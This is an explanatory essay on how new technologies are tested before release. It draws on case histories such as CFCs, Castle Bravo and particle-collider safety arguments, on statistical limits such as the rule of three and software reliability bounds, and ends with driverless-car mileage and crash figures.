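# Testing transformative technologies before release, and whether simulated premortems can help

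## What does testing a technology before release involve?

Pre-deployment testing means checking a technology before its intended users have it. Examples include load calculations for bridges, crash tests, simulated flights and drug trials with a few hundred volunteers. Testers look for failure modes, the particular ways a system can go wrong, while designers can still change the product without a recall. Test conditions always differ somewhat from ordinary use, so it takes a further argument to show that a result will hold outside the test.

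That argument is hardest to make for a transformative technology, one that people expect to change the way much of society works. The harm cars do depends on their brakes and engines, but also on where people choose to live once they can drive, which a crash test can't show.

### Four ways to learn how a technology will fail

Engineers can reason from theory, test the technology in a closed setting, simulate it, or put it into limited real use. Regulators now expect manufacturers of driverless cars, for example, to do all four. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must prove their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring the cars after release. The reasoning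 goes into a safety case, a body of evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. This approach is central to the regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

An engineer reasoning from theory uses established knowledge of materials, forces and chemistry to deduce how a new technology should behave, without observing it. The deduction holds only if the engineer has thought of every mechanism that matters. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Four before Forty* (2025), Thomas Midgley, working for General Motors in 1928, wanted a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people, and synthesised chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). His reasoning about fire and poison was sound, but it left out the ozone layer because nobody yet knew that CFCs could damage it.

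In a closed setting, such as a proving ground or a laboratory, testers observe the real technology. A test car has its actual sensors and brakes, and staff can send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van as often as they like. But because testers choose the conditions, they must assume representativeness, meaning that the test resembles real use in the respects that affect the result. For example, tests with a dummy that always crosses at walking pace provide little evidence of how the car would respond to a child who stops halfway.

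Simulation replaces the technology, its surroundings or both with a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through a mathematical model to approximate its behaviour. Where no governing equations exist, as in most models of social life, programmers instead give each simulated individual a set of local rules. Because testers observe only the model, they have to assume that the program computes it accurately and that it represents the real system well enough for their purpose. Engineers call checking the first assumption verification and checking the second validation, which they do mainly by comparing the model's output with real data. Validation is difficult because people often use simulation where real data are sparse.

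The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a good reply to philosophers who consider simulation a lesser kind of evidence because an experimenter handles the actual object and a simulator handles only a model. Experimenters do not always work on the thing they care about either, and in both cases it takes a substantial argument to show that the findings apply to the real target. A simulation of the solar system built on well-tested celestial mechanics also represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. How far to trust a simulation thus depends largely on how well people already understand what they are modelling. Engineers, for example, understand braking distances thoroughly but know much less about how pedestrians behave towards a driverless car.

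Only limited real use lets testers watch the finished technology among its users in ordinary surroundings. The disciplined way to do this is a staged trial, which starts with few people or places and expands only if the results meet conditions set in advance. Testers must assume that early users resemble later ones, that going from hundreds of users to millions causes nothing new, and that harms will appear during the trial. The last assumption can be badly wrong. Mesothelioma, the cancer caused by asbestos dust, appears only decades after exposure, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), so a trial lasting a few years would have missed it. Limited use also exposes people to any dangers the testers have not yet found.

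In practice the methods lean on one another. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how an assessor could estimate the risk that a driverless car brings to the road. Recordings of everyday traffic show how often each kind of situation arises, which gives its exposure. Simulations of that situation yield the probability of a crash and the probable injuries. The estimated risk is then a sum over all the situations the car is designed for:

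risk = sum of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the crash)

Track and road tests validate and complement the models behind the simulated part. The weak point is the list of situations. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of situations a car may meet in its lifetime "virtually infinite", so assessors have to select some. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is.

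### The Collingridge dilemma

This testing takes place early in a technology's life, when evidence is thinnest. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the resulting dilemma. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time a technology's effects are known, it is hard to change. Many effects appear only after people have adopted the technology and adjusted their lives to it, and the people and firms that have adjusted then have reasons to resist change.

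The motor car went through both phases. Edwardian Britain had fewer than 100,000 cars, and the main complaint about them was dust. *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, an item in the trade paper Commercial Motor on material prepared for a government inquiry, reports that an officer of the motorists' own associations considered dust the chief cause of feeling against the car. In Hansard (1906), the record of Parliament, a minister tells a member that he is forwarding local bodies' complaints about dust to the same inquiry. The commissioners concluded that the main roads had to be made fit for heavy motor traffic. This was a sensible remedy for the visible harm, and it also helped build the road network that later made the car so hard to do without.

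In 1906, nobody was complaining about photochemical smog. The chemist Haagen-Smit traced it to exhaust fumes only in the 1950s, when the car was already well on its way to being indispensable. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies, attributes this dependence to mass adoption and to the roads, car parks and repair facilities built around the car. It lists the consequences as including congestion, accidents and sedentary lifestyles, but also greater freedom.

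Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that authors who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to favour many small units over a few very large ones, to choose technologies that tolerate error, and above all to prefer decisions that they can correct later, a quality he called corrigibility. These remedies limit the consequences of a harm even when nobody predicted it.

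The dilemma is most serious for what some ethicists of technology call experimental technologies, which have too little operating experience behind them for anyone to readily judge their risks and benefits. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental in this sense. A technology can also be experimental in some respects and not in others. Running a nuclear reactor is arguably no longer experimental after more than fifty years of practice, but storing nuclear waste safely for up to 10,000 years still is. On this view, releasing an experimental technology is itself an experiment on society and has to meet ethical conditions, much as a medical experiment does. Laboratory tests and simulations can reduce the uncertainty before release, but they do not provide operating experience.

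### Where the dilemma is mild and where it is severe

Societies do manage some new risks, so the dilemma cannot be literally true. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) accepts that the tension is real but argues that its severity varies widely between cases. Managing a risk requires knowledge of the harm and its causes, as well as control, meaning the legal, political and technical capacity to intervene. A society can have plenty of one and little of the other. Reviewing some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, Parson identifies three kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed well and three that they have managed badly.

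New technologies are easiest to test when they do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine may be hard to understand, but its pollutants can be measured, and chemists know what they do in the air. Most of the big successes of environmental regulation involved technologies of this kind. Even so, regulators usually act late, which counts as success only if the damage is reversible. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

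Complex systems such as nuclear power stations and airliners have a small chance of failing disastrously, and nobody can calculate all the ways they might fail. Precautions built into the equipment and routines protect the public: redundant safety layers, a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, competent operators, and almost no political opposition to strictness. By the estimates Parson uses, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause some 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He adds that a low death toll over a few decades cannot prove that people are managing the risk of a rare catastrophe well, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious unresolved risks.

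Parson's remaining example of success, and the most debatable, concerns dangers from scientific research itself. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that organisms with recombined DNA might escape and spread. Very little was known and experts disagreed, but control was strong because public agencies fund much of the research and the researchers form a small, close-knit community. The researchers observed a moratorium while they assessed the risk, then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible followed, which is consistent with good management but also, as Parson concedes, with a reckless step that happened to turn out well.

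Nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists identified a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. CFCs are the standard example. They had been on the market for decades when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy stratospheric ozone. These claims are uncertain at first and threaten established businesses, so honest scientific doubt becomes hard to tell apart from paid advocacy. Parson concludes that the discovery of a new mechanism of harm predicts such disputes better than the arrival of a new technology does.

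Societies have also struggled with technologies whose risks depend mainly on how people and institutions respond to them. One of his examples is the effect of smartphones on road safety. Another is fuel economy. When cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, and the extra driving can undo up to a third of the saving. People learn about such risks late because the behaviour does not exist until the product does. The risks are also hard to control, since the same device can do good or harm depending on how it is used, and policing that use may infringe liberties that people value.

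The last problem is that some technologies are poorly defined. Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology are each a loose collection of methods that the public discusses under one name. A rule based on that name may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and small technical changes can put work outside the rule, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

Parson offers these as overlapping patterns, not a taxonomy. He bases them on well-known cases rather than a systematic count, and another scholar might sort some of them differently. The distinction still matters for testing before release because the methods described above suit some kinds of risk much better than others. A laboratory can measure a car's exhaust gases before the car goes on sale more easily than it can measure a social response that has yet to occur, and transformative technologies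 are by definition those whose effects depend on such responses. Parson expects the harder kinds of risk to become more common. He proposes, among other things, a more exploratory style of risk assessment that is disciplined but willing to speculate about how people might want to use a new capability.

### From suspicion to action

One existing speculative exercise is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Experiments can test whether this improves foresight. A simulated premortem environment would extend the idea by letting people run a technology in a virtual setting before release to find out how it would fail.

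Testing aims to narrow the gap between theory and action, which consists of two delays. The first is between suspecting a failure and knowing of it with reasonable confidence, and the second is between knowing and acting. There may also be a long period before anyone suspects anything, which for CFCs lasted from 1928 to 1974. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, 13 years after the first warning, and both delays fell within that time. That was a favourable case, which GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes to clear stakes, available substitutes and a limited number of parties.

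Leaded petrol went far worse. Concerns arose in 1924, when five workers died after convulsions at a Standard Oil refinery, yet almost all petrol still contained lead until the 1970s, according to Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. The agency chose hazards that proved real, so such histories cannot show how many early warnings proved unfounded, or what it would have cost to heed them all.

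Past cases help show which delay a better test could shorten. The European Environment Agency distinguishes harms that nobody could have foreseen from those where officials ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. A simulation that exposes a failure mode might raise suspicion sooner and supply some of the evidence needed to confirm it. But officials may still be slow to act on what they know, because prevention has a visible cost that particular people must pay soon, while the costs of doing nothing are spread widely and fall later. Across its cases, the agency judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

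## Why can theory alone not show that a new technology is safe?

The first evidence that a new technology is safe often comes from theory. That evidence can be good for familiar dangers, such as exhaust gases, but it is weaker for unfamiliar ones because any part of the reasoning may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the reasoning behind a risk estimate into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. She combines it with the observed positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and nearby bodies to build a model, then calculates the asteroid's path. The theory and the model are adequate if they predict what matters precisely enough to answer the question, even if they aren't exactly true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is still adequate for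 many purposes, although physicists have a better theory.

Experts have made mistakes in all three. For more than thirty years biologists accepted that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Ord and colleagues also cite hospital studies implying that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though staff have every reason to get simple sums right. Mistakes in a model can be harder to spot because they are often omissions, as when Midgley left out the ozone layer, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal them.

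Two predictions by designers of nuclear weapons show how hard it is to judge such reasoning from the outside. The designers correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not end life on Earth, but their prediction about a single test in the Pacific was badly wrong.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off runaway fusion in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised this with colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project. Their calculations indicated that a bomb could not ignite the air. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. By then atomic bombs had exploded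 without igniting the atmosphere, but the report also covered far more powerful thermonuclear bombs, which nobody had yet built.

A nuclear fire would spread through the air only if each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost. The energy would come mainly from nitrogen nuclei reacting with each other. Most of the loss would come from electrons, which pick up energy in collisions and quickly radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy would escape instead of keeping the region hot.

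Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which put the likelihood of a reaction at about sixteen times the highest value measured for neutrons striking nitrogen. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

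One result did worry the physicists. The ratio of energy losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, became small at around 100 billion degrees. According to the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce such heat. In a fireball that size, the escaping radiation would also take more energy from the electrons, which would help quench the reaction.

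They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they could not rule out a more complex kind of burning, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Later tests supported their main conclusion. The largest, of a Soviet bomb in 1961, released 50 megatons, the energy of 50 million tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

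### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the device released 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) contrasts this error with the correct ignition study and asks what other dangers scientists may fail to anticipate.

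The first full-scale American thermonuclear test was Ivy Mike, on November 1, 1952, not Bravo, as Nielsen says. The difference matters because Mike had gone almost exactly as predicted. Its expected yield was 10 megatons and its actual yield was 10.4, according to *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet's 2013 history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Mike was a refrigerated apparatus that filled a three-storey building. Bravo used a new solid fuel containing lithium, as a step towards a bomb an aircraft could carry.

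The usual explanation for Bravo's yield is that its designers misunderstood this fuel. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in the device was lithium-6, the form the designers knew would contribute to the explosion. They supposedly assumed that the rest, lithium-7, was inert, but fast neutrons turn it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Nielsen tells this story, and Ord and colleagues use it as their leading example of a faulty model.

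Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. They agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Estimates of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when researchers at Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. Their evidence is itself a calculation, though two laboratories made it separately. If they are right, people have misunderstood for seventy years why the prediction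 failed.

The yield was less of a surprise than is often believed. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the scientists running the test had asked the designers to calculate a maximum as well. The designers put it at about 15 megatons, a yield they did not expect but which "should be allowed for in safety considerations". The scientific commander, William Ogle, based the distances for aircraft on an even higher figure, which may have prevented immediate deaths.

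The fallout harmed people. Within five hours, potentially lethal amounts were landing on uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. About 665 people on inhabited islands received excessive doses, and a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died. Planners had considered this danger and concluded that the inhabited atolls were safe. They expected the explosion to carry much of its debris into the stratosphere, where fine particles would stay aloft until they had dispersed and lost most of their radioactivity. Mike seemed to support this idea, since searchers had accounted for only about 5 per cent of its debris. But the missing debris could also have landed where nobody found it.

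The planners added safety margins rather than rely on the idea completely. They allowed for 12 hours of dangerous fallout, although experience suggested six. They counted smaller particles than earlier studies had considered necessary, which doubled the danger zone, and they widened the zone's angle on each side from 10 degrees to 15. But they applied all these margins to a model in which the fallout came from a column of debris 15 miles wide. Most of it actually came from a cloud about 100 miles wide at the base of the stratosphere, and this cloud contained coarse coral particles that fell quickly.

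Kunkle and Ristvet judge that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if Bravo had released only the energy its designers expected, because the cloud would still have been enormous. A 7-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes.

### Could anyone have known which prediction to trust?

Some differences between the predictions were visible beforehand. The ignition study was designed to find a limit and used an assumption chosen to be extreme, so an error in the figure for nitrogen would have mattered only if the true value was worse than that assumption. Bravo's expected yield was a best estimate, so the true yield could have been higher or lower. The designers' upper limit for Bravo, which served the same purpose as the ignition study, roughly held.

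This is a reason to prefer cautious limits to best estimates, but the fallout forecast was cautious too. Its generous allowances for particle size and wind could not make up for a source of fallout missing from the model. The ignition study could have failed in the same way, as it acknowledged by mentioning other modes of burning.

Past success was also a poor guide. After the Mike test, a reviewer had reason to trust Los Alamos's yield forecasts and some reason to think that debris would stay aloft. A careful reviewer in 1954 might have trusted the ignition study more than the fallout forecast, because so many of the study's assumptions overstated the danger. But nobody could have shown that the chance of a serious flaw in either was close to zero.

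### Counting the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. What people need to know is P(X), the probability of catastrophe all things considered:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

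The second half of the sum covers the possibility that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that risk at one in a thousand too. The sum is:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

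The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even a report that declares a catastrophe impossible leaves some risk, because its argument may be flawed.

The correction matters only when the stated probability is very small and the stakes are high. Adding one in a million to a stated risk of 10 per cent changes almost nothing. An extra one in a million chance is worth considering if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

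When a theory puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher than stated but lower by at most one in a billion. For a middling probability, uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Researchers who studied a large database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, though physics papers may contain fewer errors than medical ones.

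Reviewers can refine the estimate by judging the theory, the model and the calculation separately, then multiplying their confidence in each. A reviewer who is 99.9 per cent confident in the theory, 99 per cent in the model given that theory and 99.5 per cent in the calculation would be about 98.4 per cent confident in all three together. That leaves a chance of roughly 1 in 60 that something is wrong.

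### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tried their method on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

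That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk estimated in the analysis.

The safety argument turned out to have a flaw that the experts had missed. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger.

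The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might create black holes. Physicists had mostly assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added two safety arguments in case it did not. A lasting black hole should be unable to shed its electric charge, so any danger should already be evident from the ones that cosmic rays produce. If it could shed its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or belong to a type that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

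Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails, but they doubted that it was enough. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They saw no basis for such confidence without further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not settle the question, though they did not claim to have shown that the collider was dangerous.

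Mangano was far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. A number that small can describe the risk only if the physics argument is sound, and it cannot include the chance of a human mistake.

The obvious weakness of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk that remains if the argument fails. There are usually no data on it, so a critic can fairly say that the method replaces a calculated number with a guess. In the worked example, that guess determines nearly the whole answer. If the reader had chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been about two in a billion, only twice the report's own figure.

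Ord and colleagues admit that the figure is very hard to estimate, but argue that even crude estimates can show when a report's number is untrustworthy, and that anyone who relies on a very low figure should justify it. Leaving the figure out amounts to guessing that it is zero. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that reports should be taken at face value, the one in a billion in the example still rises to about one in ten million.

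This seems right about who has to provide the argument, but it does not show how likely harm is if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so when one fails, people have to rely on whatever other reasons they have to think the harm possible. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the formula gives no reason to worry about pencils. Strangelets were different because there was a proposed mechanism for the harm, though it was speculative.

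The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for producing a final figure. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A second argument helps less if it shares a theory or data set with the first. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that forecasters test their methods on smaller, more common accidents where possible. Their own paper illustrates the value of repetition, since its lithium-7 story is mistaken according to Bates and Chadwick, although the formula does not depend on that story.

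### Effects that depend on the surroundings

Even a perfect theory of the Bravo device could not by itself have predicted whom it would hurt, because that also depended on planners' decisions about evacuation. Before the Mike test, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For the test series that included Bravo, planners avoided evacuations because budgets were tight and Mike had seemed harmless.

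Philosophers make a more general version of this point when they criticise technological determinism, here meaning the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. An ethicist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute considers this criticism the most compelling objection to judging new technologies in advance. A technology has to work within existing institutions, and people use it in ways its designers never imagined. Early critics of the internet, for example, reasoned that recommendation software would trap people in bubbles of like-minded opinion because it could, but what happened was much more complicated.

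The ethicist replies that forecasters can make more modest forecasts. They can look for affordances, the properties of a technology that make some outcomes likelier without making them inevitable, and ask what hazards these create in today's society. Researchers did this when they warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would lead to discrimination. The ethicist argues that the harm has been smaller than feared partly because developers acted on the warnings. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the harm could also have been smaller than feared if the warnings were exaggerated.

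This approach works only within what the ethicist calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from existing technology and institutions. Forecasters have to assume that society stays roughly fixed while they predict a technology's effects on it. That is a fair approximation for a minor invention, but a transformative technology changes the laws, habits and markets that forecasters take as given, so a theory of its effects becomes less reliable the more successful the technology is.

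## How much testing would show that a rare failure is rare?

Reasoning about a technology can go wrong, so testers might instead run the technology many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for tail risks, which are harms too rare to appear in an ordinary sample yet severe enough to matter. Testers will usually see no such failures, and then have to decide how much their absence proves.

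### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n trials safely is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would have been surprising. By convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

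(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If 300 volunteers take a drug and none has a seizure, the true risk could still be 1 in 100. If the risk were any higher, a trial of that size would produce at least one seizure more than 95 per cent of the time. The rule also applies to running time, so t hours without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/t failures per hour.

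The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the product stays the same throughout, and that testers notice every failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures of a critical system is fewer than one per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this strict target reasonable. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life, it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

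By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this target. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine running day and night, or 340 years on a thousand.

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot measure software reliability at this level. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and each one causes a failure only when a particular input arrives, so failures look random even though the program is not. They took a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely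 allow more than ten.

They also considered two shortcuts, the first of which is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system acts only once a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But a flight control computer takes in ten or more inputs every second, so there is little idle time to skip.

The other shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extend the line. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing the first few bugs from a program cut its failure probability from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

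Testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only if the count of failure-free hours starts again from zero.

Regulators have long known about this problem. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the guidance for certifying aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating them. It prescribed good development practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

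### What a clean record is worth

The rule of three gives a bound, but passengers might prefer to know the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated it using Bayes' theorem, which combines what people believed before a test with what the test showed. They represented ignorance by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After T hours without a failure, each rate λ loses weight in proportion to e^(−λT), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging over all the rates gives:

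P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running for another million. Testers would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

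An engineer is never that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting point is unrealistic. So they also asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their most favourable example, the person had to put the chance at 46 per cent before the test, which then raised it by only four percentage points.

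A strong prior belief could come from the record of the people and methods behind the product. But if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of calculation gives a one in twelve chance that it will miss the target the next time, which is high for an airliner.

Very reliable systems do exist, but it is hard to know beforehand that a system will be one. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were from the records of many switches already in service.

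### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts

Engineers do produce figures as low as one in a billion, generally by multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. A few thousand tests of each pump would then support a figure that would take three million tests to support if the pumps were tested as a pair.

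Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flood will disable both pumps. The chance of losing all cooling is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the multiplied figure. A third pump in the same basement would hardly reduce that chance.

For electronic hardware, engineers can make it plausible that units fail independently by giving each its own power supply and shielding. Some hoped to do the same for software by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculated the risk for three versions, each with a one in a million chance of error per run. If errors are independent, the chance that two or more versions err together is about 3 in a trillion per run, or 1 in 100 million over an hour at one run per second. Without that assumption, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

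John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the rest are more likely to fail too. Having several versions still improved reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

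Testing cannot show that versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

One solution is to rely less on the software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further protection needed.

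### Driverless cars

Driverless cars raise the same problem on a more manageable scale, because road deaths are also rare for each mile driven. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than that. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

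That was the best case, with no deaths at all. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers but still had some fatal crashes, testing would need to cover 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost the 275 million miles in the best case. It had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. The total three months earlier was 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that rate the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. But it covered that distance as a taxi service on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would collect this evidence before release.

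Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. Its published reductions imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

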